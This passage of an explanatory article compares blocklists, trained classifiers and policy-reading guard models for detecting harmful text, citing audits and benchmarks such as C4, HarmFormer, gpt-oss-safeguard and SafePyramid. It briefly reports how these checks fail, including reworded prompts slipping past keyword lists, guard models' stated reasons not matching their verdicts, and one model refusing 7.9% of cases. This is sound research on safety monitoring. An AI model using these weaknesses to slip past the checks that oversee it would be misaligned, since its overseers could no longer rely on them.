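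The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. That is 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the average removed page was more than three times as long as the average page kept. A long page is more likely to contain any given word, so a rule that acts on a single match removes long pages more often.

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The share of pages removed by mistake was probably large, but it is unclear because a group's subject doesn't show whether each page in it was harmless.

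The losses were also uneven. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in what the researchers call Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of those in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets assigned the dialect labels, so they are rough, but the gap is very wide. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were also more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample of removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the removals in that sample were correct, but the list also removed pages about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

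Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build training sets from the web. Their audit is strong evidence against C4's list, which removed a document after one match and whose words have many ordinary uses, but weaker evidence against a list of specialist terms that requires two matches. Still, the biology list flagged a similar share of documents, and some of its mistakes were just as strange. O'Brien and colleagues printed a few randomly chosen documents that the list and classifier had together removed. These include a report on oil prices and an article about a cancelled college basketball tournament, both of which mention Covid, and a programmer's question about protecting his code. The researchers did not check whether the filter removed more of some people's writing than of others', and their general tests would not have revealed such a difference.

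### When a list is the right tool

A word list works best when a hazard is hard to discuss without its special terms and people have no reason to avoid them. Biologists use standard names in their papers because they want colleagues to find and understand their work. But people who know that a filter is checking their words may choose different ones. Zhang and colleagues found that their keyword list did much worse on deliberately reworded prompts.

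Word lists are also more useful when the hazard consists of precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can keep out knowledge, because a model gets it from relatively few documents, but can't keep out habits such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They tested a small model that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text. It was only slightly harder to retrain for harmful purposes than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to mislead with examples in a prompt. Filtering training data with a list of insults would therefore be a poor way to make a model polite, even if the list were accurate.

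False alarms must also do little harm. A language model developer can lose 30 million harmless documents out of 410 million with almost no change in the model's test scores. The same list would not work for moderating a forum for biology students. The harmless texts in the paper-based test were mostly about general biology, and the list's precision and recall on that test imply that it flagged about 53% of them.

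If a classifier or a person checks each flag, a list with low precision can still be useful, because a false alarm only adds the time of a second reading. The list's misses then matter much more, since nothing else examines the pages it passes. An operator who uses a list this way needs somebody to label a random sample of the passed pages, and to do so again as the subject's vocabulary changes.

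## The case for classifiers trained on examples

Supporters of trained classifiers propose using the moderator's judgement without asking her to write rules. She labels texts as hazardous or harmless, and a program finds what the hazardous ones have in common.

What the program can learn depends on how it represents text. The simplest classifiers only count words. Later ones also use similarities between words, and most current ones represent each word together with its context.

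### Counting words

Naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters, compares how often each word occurs in hazardous and harmless examples. Suppose a moderator has labelled four sentences.

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| Watch your back tonight. | Hazardous |
| You will regret this. | Hazardous |
| Watch the game tonight. | Harmless |
| You will love this. | Harmless |

The classifier calculates the odds that a new text, made up of the words w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>n</sub>, is hazardous:

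odds = [P(hazardous) / P(harmless)] × [P(w<sub>1</sub> | hazardous) / P(w<sub>1</sub> | harmless)] × … × [P(w<sub>n</sub> | hazardous) / P(w<sub>n</sub> | harmless)]

Here P(hazardous) is the share of examples with that label, and P(w | hazardous) is the chance that a word drawn at random from the hazardous examples is w. Each label has two sentences, so the first fraction is 1. The word "your" occurs once among the eight words of the hazardous sentences and never in the harmless ones, so its fraction would have a denominator of zero. To prevent this, the program adds one to the count of each of the 11 different words under both labels, which raises each total from 8 to 19. "Your" then has a probability of 2/19 in hazardous text and 1/19 in harmless text, so it doubles the odds that a text is hazardous.

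"Back" also doubles the odds, while "watch" is equally common under both labels and leaves them unchanged. "Watch your back" therefore has odds of 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, or a probability of 4/5, which is sensible. But "Your back will love this mattress" has odds of 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 × ½ × 1 = 2, or a probability of 2/3. Only "love" lowers the odds, and the program skips "mattress" because it was in none of the examples. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would flag this advertisement.

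Naive Bayes is called naive because it treats each word as separate evidence. A word changes the odds by the same factor whatever surrounds it, so the classifier works like a word list with weights. It improves on a blocklist because the weights come from data and harmless words can outweigh suspicious ones, but it still can't tell when context changes a word's meaning.

### Borrowing from similar words

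The four-sentence classifier gives "You will rue this" odds of 1, the same as a coin toss, because its examples contain "regret" but not "rue". More examples would help, but every collection lacks some words.

Word vectors reduce this problem. A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word. Programs such as Google's word2vec, released in 2013, learn the vectors from unlabelled text by predicting which words occur near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

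A classifier can learn weights for the numbers that represent each word instead of for the words themselves. Suppose each word is represented by two numbers, with "regret" as (0.9, 0.1) and "rue" as (0.8, 0.2). A classifier with the weights 2 and 1 gives "regret" a score of 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.9 and "rue" a score of 1.8. It treats the two words almost alike, although no labelled example contained "rue".

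Words that appear in similar contexts don't always have similar meanings. "Love" and "hate" fit into many of the same sentences, so their vectors are often close. Each word also has only one vector, so "shoot" has the same vector whether it means part of a tomato plant or firing a gun. And a classifier that averages the vectors in a text ignores word order.

### Words in context

A transformer, the kind of model behind today's language models, starts with one vector per token. In every layer, it calculates how relevant the other words are to a given word and adds a mixture of their vectors, weighted by relevance, to that word's own. After several layers, the vector for "back" in the threat differs from the one in the mattress advertisement.

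A final step turns the vectors into p, the probability that the text is hazardous. During training, the program compares p with the label y, which is 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless, and calculates the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the model gives a hazardous text a 0.9 probability of being hazardous, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this for many batches of examples.

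Developers usually build these classifiers by taking a transformer that has already learned from a large amount of unlabelled text and training it further on labelled examples. The ModernBERT classifier that checked the biology list's flags was trained this way.

Proponents argue that if a model represents texts with similar meanings in similar ways, it will give similar scores to a labelled threat and a new paraphrase of it. They conclude that developers need examples of dangerous text but can do without a list of its possible wordings.

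The argument can fail in two ways. A model may group texts by subject or vocabulary and miss the difference that matters. Hazardous and topical pages about self-harm are mostly alike, so the training examples must include many of both. The examples may also leave out a kind of hazard. For example, a classifier trained on the tweets from Davidson and colleagues had no examples of hateful tweets without a listed term.

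### How OpenAI made its examples

An early version of OpenAI's moderation tool shows how much work it takes to produce good examples. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how they began with written definitions of five kinds of unwanted text: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The definitions settled some hard cases. Labellers were to pass text that quoted hate speech in order to comment on it, and to mark "I will kill you" as violence, although the team conceded that the sentence might be acceptable in fiction. The team met regularly to discuss borderline cases and then rewrote the instructions.

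Labellers still made mistakes. To find them, the team split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They then checked a sample of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, people relabelled all the texts where the two differed.

A bigger problem was that some kinds of hazardous text are rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts the team sampled involved self-harm, so labelling 10,000 random prompts would turn up about four on average. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the texts that people label next. They selected a mix of random texts, texts the model scored as probably hazardous, and texts it scored close to 0.5, where it was least certain.

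To measure the benefit of active learning, OpenAI's team started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds of training. In each round, the model scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's own service, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. When the team chose the texts at random, 0.09% involved self-harm, or about two in 2,000. With active learning, the share was 1.85%, or 37 in 2,000. Active learning increased the share of the rarest category, hateful text that threatened or called for violence, 22-fold. However, if the current model confidently scores a hazardous text as harmless, that text can enter the training data only through random selection.

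For categories with hardly any examples, the team had the language model GPT-3 write some, using templates that varied details such as the narrator's age and the type of text. They also used synthetic examples to correct false associations. An earlier version of the detector had confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. To correct this, they filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with groups of people in some examples and objects, such as a black blanket, in others. They labelled only the sentences about people as hateful, so neither the colour nor the insult alone was enough to make an example hateful.

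Another version of the detector flagged the bare phrase "all immigrants". The 21 training examples that contained it came from HateCheck, and 17 of them were hateful. A few unbalanced examples can therefore be enough to teach a classifier to flag a harmless phrase.

The table shows how the detector did on text from OpenAI's own service after training on three sets of examples. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1.

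| Training examples | Hate | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.063 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.551 | 0.532 | 0.086 |
| All of these, plus 60,000 labelled texts from the service | 0.843 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

Public examples were almost useless for finding self-harm on the service. The team suspected that public text differed too much from the service's text, since many public collections consist of short posts and the service's users often sent long prompts. Training the model to represent both kinds of text alike raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 without any labels from the service, but 60,000 labelled texts raised it far more. Adding a set of unchecked synthetic text twice the size of the existing training set made the detector worse.

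These results show that a classifier needs accurately labelled examples that resemble the text it will check, not just any examples of danger. An operator may have to collect suitable examples from its own users.

### Sorting web pages with GPT-4o and HarmFormer

By 2025, developers could use a language model for most of the labelling. Mendu and colleagues did so for web pages, labelling each page safe, topical or toxic for each of five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Under illegal activities, for example, a tutorial on ethical hacking is topical and a detailed guide to fraud is toxic.

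The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the pages. They prompted it to decide whether a page promotes a harm or merely discusses it, and they improved the prompt by adding worked examples and instructions to reason step by step.

To test the prompt, the researchers needed hazardous pages that people had labelled. Few random web pages would be hazardous, so they first ran a broader prompt over a million Common Crawl pages and kept about 50,000 possible cases. The two specialists labelled 491 pages, most of them from this set. The broader prompt had found every relevant page in a trial of about 200 pages, but a trial that small could easily have lacked any kinds of hazard that the prompt misses. The 491 labelled pages would also contain few examples of those kinds.

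Measured against the specialists' labels, GPT-4o with the prompt had a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.83. Perspective had an F1 of 0.63, mainly because its recall was only 0.51. It was a weak baseline here because its makers had trained it mostly on hate, sexual content and bias, and because the researchers had to cut each page into 500-character pieces and take the highest score.

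The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompt to improve its results on the specialists' pages, so its F1 on new pages would probably be lower than 0.83. The same prompt scored much lower with other language models, with an F1 of 0.64 on Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 on Gemma 2 27B.

GPT-4o then labelled three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, another filtered collection of web text. The researchers used 253,000 of these pages to train a much smaller model, HarmFormer, leaving out most of the safe pages so that the rarer labels were better represented. HarmFormer is a 149-million-parameter version of Longformer, a transformer designed for long documents. It has five output heads, one for each harm, that each classify the page as safe, topical or toxic. It could label a news report about a riot as topical for hate and violence and safe for everything else.

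Training on examples mattered more than the choice of transformer. HateBERT, a model already adapted to hate speech, had an F1 of 0.39 on the test pages before further training and 0.81 after training on pages that GPT-4o had labelled. Longformer reached 0.83 with the same input length, 512 tokens, and 0.85 with 1,024.

The table breaks the results down by harm. All figures are F1 scores for the toxic label.

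| Harm | Toxic pages in the specialists' test | GPT-4o against the specialists | HarmFormer against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Any harm | – | 0.83 | 0.85 |

HarmFormer's score of 0.85 measures how well it agrees with GPT-4o, including where GPT-4o is wrong, because GPT-4o labelled both its training pages and its test pages. On self-inflicted harm the agreement was close, at 0.88. But GPT-4o's precision against the specialists in that category was only 0.59, which works out at ten toxic pages found and seven false alarms. Seventeen pages are too few for a reliable estimate, but a model that learned to reproduce such labels would reproduce the false alarms too.

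HarmFormer did worst on hate and violence, where it found 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled toxic. Most of its false alarms came from news reports of hateful statements or violent incidents, which belong under the topical label. GPT-4o also had trouble with these reports, so HarmFormer probably learned from inconsistent labels. Both models handled sexual content much better, perhaps because its vocabulary is more distinctive.

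The researchers ran one test of HarmFormer with labels from another source, using the 1,680 short labelled texts that Markov and colleagues had published. HarmFormer had an F1 of 0.73 and caught 84% of the hazardous texts. Its precision of 0.64 implies that it also flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. Perspective had an F1 of 0.66, and Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, scored between 0.66 and 0.70 depending on its instructions. GPT-4o with the prompt scored 0.80.

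This is the better evidence for HarmFormer, because it was trained on web pages yet did better than two established tools on short texts that someone else had labelled. Both the texts and the labeller had changed, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 reflects mistakes HarmFormer learned from GPT-4o.

### From short posts to whole pages

Learning doesn't carry over as easily in the other direction. Sood and Dandapat (2023), in *Problematic Webpage Identification*, compared a detector trained on short hateful posts with one trained on whole web pages. They found the pages by searching Google and Bing for about 45,000 posts, most of them hateful or offensive. GPT-4 labelled about 90,000 of the results as problematic, sensitive but not problematic, or clean. Its F1 was 0.89 on 1,000 pages that two specialists had labelled.

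The detector trained on posts, a version of HateBERT, had an F1 of 0.729 on the web pages, and the best one trained on pages, a Longformer, had an F1 of 0.876. A HateBERT model trained on pages scored 0.836, which suggests that nearly 11 points of the 14.7-point gap come from the training examples and four from the change of model. Much of that four-point gain is probably because the Longformer can process more of each page. The average page had about 5,350 tokens, and the limit is 512 for HateBERT and 4,096 for this Longformer. HarmFormer's limit of 1,024 tokens would cover less than a fifth of an average page.

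Some of the gain may have come from recognising websites. Sood and Dandapat gave the classifier each page's web address and title along with its text. They had also added 17,000 clean pages to the data only because the addresses belonged to sports or shopping sites, so a classifier could label those pages correctly from the address alone. Given just the body text, the Longformer had an F1 of 0.769, only four points above the detector trained on posts. OpenAI's experience with public data suggests that a detector trained on posts is probably worse at judging web pages, but this study doesn't reliably show how much worse.

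### An audit of a page classifier

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier that scores pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful). They trained it on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, and released it in the hope that other developers would adopt it as a standard tool for cleaning training data.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran this classifier over a collection of about 1.15 trillion tokens and had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore some of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents to which the classifier gave the top score of 5, Claude gave only 2.7% a 5 and gave 61% a 0 or 1, which the researchers count as benign. Typical false alarms included source code, spam, safety data sheets and records of who owns a web address. Claude also lowered the scores of 98% of the documents the classifier had scored 4.

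Claude's scores can also be wrong, and some of the disagreement is only about how harmful a document is. Claude gave a score between 2 and 4 to more than a third of the documents the classifier scored 5, so an operator who wanted to flag anything mildly harmful would judge the classifier less harshly. A top score for source code is harder to defend. A likely cause is that the classifier's training examples came from FineWeb, which consists of ordinary web pages, while the collection that Minder and colleagues scored was more varied.

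The false alarms did little damage in this project because Minder and colleagues used the scores to decide which documents should get a short added comment about values. A false alarm meant a needless comment on a harmless document. A developer who deleted everything with a score of 5 would have lost mostly benign text. The audit covered only documents with scores of 3 or more, so it could not measure how many hazardous documents the classifier had missed.

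A score that measures agreement with the labeller can't reveal this kind of failure, and newer classifiers still depend on such scores. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label documents for 18 properties, including a five-level rating of how safe the content is. Several larger models supplied the training labels, following a guide of about 8,000 words. Some of these models' content filters blocked problematic documents, and the team had to label a few by hand. The best propella model scored 0.78 for overall agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 is perfect. Idahl and colleagues warn that their models and Gemini may share mistakes that only human labels would expose.

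Training on many examples can average out a labeller's random slips, but it can't correct a mistake that the labeller makes consistently. Even the averaging may have limits. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a classifier with an F1 of 0.94 against labels from Claude Sonnet 4, but also reports that classifiers for whole documents generalised poorly when trained on low-quality labels.

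Checking whether a small classifier inherited mistakes from the large model that labelled its training pages would not require people to label hundreds of thousands of pages. Mendu and colleagues had 491 pages labelled by specialists, and Sood and Dandapat had 1,000. Both teams used those pages to assess the large model, but neither reported how the small classifier did on them.

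## The case for models that reason from a written policy

Mendu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written account of what makes a page toxic, then trained a smaller classifier on its answers. Supporters of models that reason from a written policy would often skip the smaller classifier and have the language model judge every text itself.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a trained classifier never processes the policy its labellers followed, so people must label more examples and retrain it when the policy changes or a new kind of hazard appears. A language model has already learned from general text how people use words like "encourage", "report" and "joke". If it has also learned to apply rules to texts, it may need only a definition of a new hazard to detect it, even if the hazard arose after its training.

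Someone still has to notice the hazard and define it in words, and finding the words was the hard part of building expert systems. But a policy can be much looser than a hand-written rule. For example, a policy can allow obvious jokes and leave the model to recognise them, whereas a rule has to specify which patterns of words make a joke.

### One judgement, step by step

Suppose a dare called the owl challenge spreads among schoolchildren, who stay awake for as many nights as they can. The operator of a school forum writes a short policy:

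1. Flag any post that encourages readers to try the owl challenge.
2. Do not flag a post that reports on the challenge or warns against it.
3. Flag even a report or a warning if it invites readers to beat a record.

A pupil then posts: "Two boys in my year fell asleep in Monday's maths exam because of the owl challenge. The nurse says it's dangerous, so please don't try it. The record here is 61 hours, by the way. Bet nobody in Year 10 can beat that."

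A blocklist containing "owl challenge" would flag this post, but also every warning about the dare. A classifier whose training examples predate the dare might well treat the post as ordinary talk about exams.

A policy-reading model receives the policy and the post as one text and continues it one token at a time, generating its reasoning first and the label last. The reasoning might start with the post's subject, the owl challenge, and its final sentence, which sounds like encouragement. It might then turn to the exception in clause 2, which seems to apply because the post reports on two boys and repeats a nurse's warning. Finally, it might match the bet about Year 10 to clause 3, which overrides the exception, so the label is "flag".

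The main reason to expect written reasoning to help is that each token the model generates becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. When the model reaches the label, it has already written that the post invites readers to beat a record, which makes "flag" more likely.

If the operator deleted clause 3, the same post should pass, because the exception would then apply in full.

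### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight policy-reading models with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both are versions of its general-purpose gpt-oss models and use a method OpenAI developed for Safety Reasoner, a tool it runs on its own services.

OpenAI describes training Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. The model received policy-labelling tasks and earned a reward when its judgement matched that of human experts. The method therefore needs labelled examples, but they can be of other hazards. The model should learn from them how to get from a policy to a label.

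OpenAI tested each model by giving it several policies at once, and counted a text as a success only if the model labelled it correctly under all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the scores, along with F1 on the set of short texts that Markov and colleagues published in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot.

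| Model | Correct under all policies | F1, 2022 texts | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |

Training on policies raised the larger model's score on the hardest test from 32.5% to 46.3%, slightly above the score of GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI describes as much bigger. Training therefore seems able to improve how well a model applies a policy without making it more capable in general.

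The 46.3% score is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not report how many policies each text came with. If errors under different policies were independent, the score would imply about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies per text and about 93% with ten.

The 2022 texts are the same ones on which HarmFormer scored an F1 of 0.73 and GPT-4o scored 0.80. OpenAI's models had an advantage on these texts because OpenAI had overseen the labelling and wrote the policies for this test.

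OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends them for more complex risks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) lists scores for many detectors on a version of the ToxicChat dataset, which give an idea of the difference. A classifier built on T5-Large, an older and far smaller model, and trained on ToxicChat's own examples had an F1 of 0.822. Two detectors that Islam and colleagues trained on other safety datasets scored 0.704 and 0.693.

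Gpt-oss-safeguard scored two or three points below a small classifier trained on the right examples, and about ten points above detectors trained on different ones. These gaps are rough, because the two teams may have tested somewhat differently. They match what supporters of policy-reading models would predict, but they also suggest that an operator with plenty of good labels has little reason to switch to such a model.

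Even a model that reasons from a written policy benefits from a few examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends putting four to six short labelled examples in the policy, close to the line between what it forbids and what it allows. An operator could make these up in an hour, so the claim that the method needs no examples is nearly true.

The guide also advises policy writers to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to avoid vague words like "usually". It suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, though the models can handle about 10,000, and warns that each additional policy slightly lowers accuracy. Many organisations have policies longer than the guide suggests, with exceptions that refer to other rules.

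### SafePyramid

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on longer policies. Its benchmark has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, in ten areas such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules. A model has to list every rule the conversation breaks.

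In one conversation, a start-up founder wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. The chatbot keeps recommending a lawyer but also helps him with the plan. The easiest policy for this conversation has 17 rules, and the conversation breaks six of them.

At the easiest level, the rules are separate, so a model can check them one by one. About half the rules are distractors that cover the same topic but forbid things the chatbot did not do.

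The middle level links the rules. An exception can excuse a broken rule, and a condition can make a rule stricter. In a conversation about a person's social media posts, for example, a question about location data triggers a requirement for written consent, so advice that would otherwise be acceptable breaks a rule.

At the hardest level, the researchers rewrote the linked policies using invented concepts, which each policy defines. A model can't rely on what it already knows about privacy if the policy never mentions privacy by name.

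Language models wrote nearly all of this material. Grok 4.1 produced the conversations, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote the policies for one level. For each policy, three models that had not written it then voted on which of its rules a conversation broke. Human experts checked random samples and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time.

The table shows how often four of the models found the exact set of broken rules.

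| Model | Separate rules | Linked rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first overall on a score that also gives credit for near misses, but Claude Opus 4.7 found more exact sets at two of the three levels. They ran the test in the first half of 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the figures may understate what the best current models can do.

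Long policies caused most of gpt-oss-safeguard's collapse on linked rules. When the researchers asked it about one rule at a time and supplied only the relevant parts of the policy, its exact-set score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% on linked rules and from 0.2% to 8.0% on invented concepts. This fits OpenAI's advice to keep policies short. GPT-5.5 also improved on linked rules, from 35.3% to 51.5%, but did slightly worse at the other two levels.

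Some of the mistakes resemble those of much older detectors. With separate rules, GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook a claim that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else for the chatbot's own view. HateCheck found the same weakness with negation and quotation in 2020. With linked rules, a common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it did not apply.

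### What exact-set scoring hides

A model that labels 32 rules correctly and one incorrectly gets the same exact-set score as a model that labels all 33 incorrectly. If a model labels each rule correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it labels all *n* rules in a policy correctly is

P(exact set) = *a*<sup>*n*</sup>, so *a* = P(exact set)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

The easiest policies have 16.1 rules on average, so GPT-5.5's score of 54.0% implies a per-rule accuracy of 0.540<sup>1/16.1</sup>, or about 96%. The table gives this approximation for all three levels.

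| GPT-5.5 | Separate rules | Linked rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules per policy | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Broken rules per conversation | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Exact set found | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Implied accuracy per rule | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| F1 on broken rules | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

By this estimate, the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% could happen even if accuracy per rule stayed the same, because the policies with linked rules are longer and there are more chances to make a mistake.

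The errors are probably not independent, since one misunderstanding of a conversation can lead to several wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues also report the rule disagreement rate, which doesn't assume independence. It is the number of wrongly labelled rules divided by the number that are broken, flagged or both. GPT-5.5's rates were 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8%. If it missed broken rules about as often as it flagged unbroken ones, its accuracy per rule was about 96%, 96% and 92.5%, close to the estimates from the exact-set scores.

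Because most rules in a policy are unbroken, however, accuracy per rule makes the model look better than it is. F1 is more informative, and it follows directly from the disagreement rate *D*:

F1 = 2(1 − *D*) / (2 − *D*).

GPT-5.5 applied policies with separate rules well, scoring an F1 of 0.95. Its F1 fell slightly to 0.92 when the rules were linked, and more sharply to 0.82 when the policy used invented concepts, which the model had to learn from the policy itself.

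The invented concepts are a harsh test of whether these models can handle new hazards. An operator who wanted to ban the owl challenge would describe it in everyday words, as in the two easier levels. Zhang and colleagues present the invented concepts as a diagnostic tool and do not claim that real policies resemble them.

Errors in SafePyramid's labels could also make models look worse than they are. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would match all the official labels for only about 85% of the easiest policies and 72% of the hardest. The researchers did not test trained moderators, who might also make a mistake somewhere in a list of 33 rules.

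In another respect, the scores overstate GPT-5.5's performance, because the researchers left out the 7.9% of cases it refused to answer. An operator would have to send those cases to another model or a person.

Since the average conversation breaks about six rules, SafePyramid also provides little evidence of how often a model would flag a conversation that breaks none. An operator who only has to decide whether to remove a post may care more about those false alarms than about the exact set of broken rules, which matters more to someone who has to tell a user which rules he broke.

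### Whether the verdict comes from the policy

A model can label a text correctly without using the policy, because it already has a general idea of what is dangerous. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by taking texts that broke a rule and removing only that rule from the policy, so that the correct label became "safe". This is the same change as deleting clause 3 from the owl challenge policy.

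Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of these cases. When it wrote out its reasoning, the figure rose to 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained specifically to enforce policies supplied by the user, changed its verdict in only 36%. It may have learned what violations usually look like rather than how to check the text against the rules.

The order of the rules also affected the verdicts, although it should not. When Li and colleagues shuffled the policies, Qwen3-4B's verdicts stayed the same about 80% of the time without written reasoning and 89% with it.

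These models are small, and the best large ones probably follow a policy better. GPT-5.5 could hardly have reached an F1 of 0.82 on invented concepts by relying on its general idea of danger. But the risk that a model will make little use of the policy is serious for an operator whose policy allows something that others forbid. On a forum for crime writers, such a model would keep flagging villains' threats however clearly the policy permitted them.

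### Whether written reasoning is what helps

Written reasoning helped Qwen3-4B on both of these tests, and SafePyramid has similar evidence for a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings and compared the results using the score that gives credit for near misses. More reasoning made little difference with separate rules, but it added 5.5 points with linked rules and 14.5 points with invented concepts.

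The reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determine its verdict. OpenAI did not directly train the written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard, and warns that it can contain made-up content, including statements that do not match the policy.

A verdict can contradict the reasons given for it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this happens in *ConsisGuard*. A model may describe a post as a dare to beat a record and then label it safe, or describe it as a harmless warning and then flag it. The researchers had a language model score, from 1 to 10, how well each verdict followed from the reasons and how well the reasons followed from the policy. Texts with lower scores tended to have less accurate labels.

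Wang and colleagues then trained models to be more consistent. They first had a larger model write reasons for known verdicts and kept only the examples in which policy, reasons and verdict agreed. They then adjusted the smaller model so that the parts of its network most involved in reasoning and in labelling stayed closely linked. Both kinds of contradiction became less common, but accuracy was only slightly better than that of GuardReasoner-8B, an earlier detector that also writes out its reasons. Average F1 was 0.816 on users' prompts, compared with 0.808 for GuardReasoner-8B, and 0.817 on chatbots' replies, compared with 0.812.

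The researchers also tested models with one of the steps left out. On users' prompts, a small model without the example-writing step was more consistent than the same model without the linking step (8.53 versus 8.20) but much less accurate (an F1 of 0.741 versus 0.806). Within a single model, muddled reasons and wrong labels do go together, perhaps because difficult texts produce both. Consistent reasons are still valuable to a moderator reviewing an appeal.

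A more direct test is to remove the written reasoning. Islam and colleagues started with a teacher model that writes three passages about each prompt: the most plausible innocent reading, the most plausible harmful reading, and a comparison of the two. They then trained a student model, LR-Guard, that writes none of these. Instead, it adds 32 special tokens to the prompt, divided into one group per passage, and processes everything in a single pass. Training pushed the student's internal activations at each group of tokens towards the teacher's activations while writing the corresponding passage.

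LR-Guard had a higher F1 than its teacher in six of nine combinations of training data and test data, and it was about 19 times as fast. All nine differences in F1 were smaller than 1.5 points, so it is safest to treat the two as performing equally well. LR-Guard may also have benefited from training on the datasets' own labels, which the researchers used to override the teacher's wrong answers.

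Islam and colleagues tested whether the special tokens mattered by swapping in activations from other prompts. Activations from a prompt with the opposite label generally made LR-Guard less confident in the right answer, so the tokens carry information about the verdict. This does not prove that they carry anything like the teacher's argument.

LR-Guard's tests used fixed definitions of harm, which a model may not need to reason to apply. On WildGuardMix, one of the test datasets, a detector with no reasoning step had an F1 of 0.889, the same as LR-Guard, and the teacher had 0.891. All three had trained on examples from the same collection.

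Li and colleagues provide better evidence about policies that a model receives along with the text. They trained a four-billion-parameter model, LPG, to reason in a few internal steps, and tested it on policies with an average of about 14 rules. Some of the policies had shuffled or deleted rules. The model was right 68.1% of the time with no reasoning steps, 72.2% with ten internal steps, and about 73.1% with written reasoning. The internal steps therefore provided most of the benefit of written reasoning, at least in this one small model.

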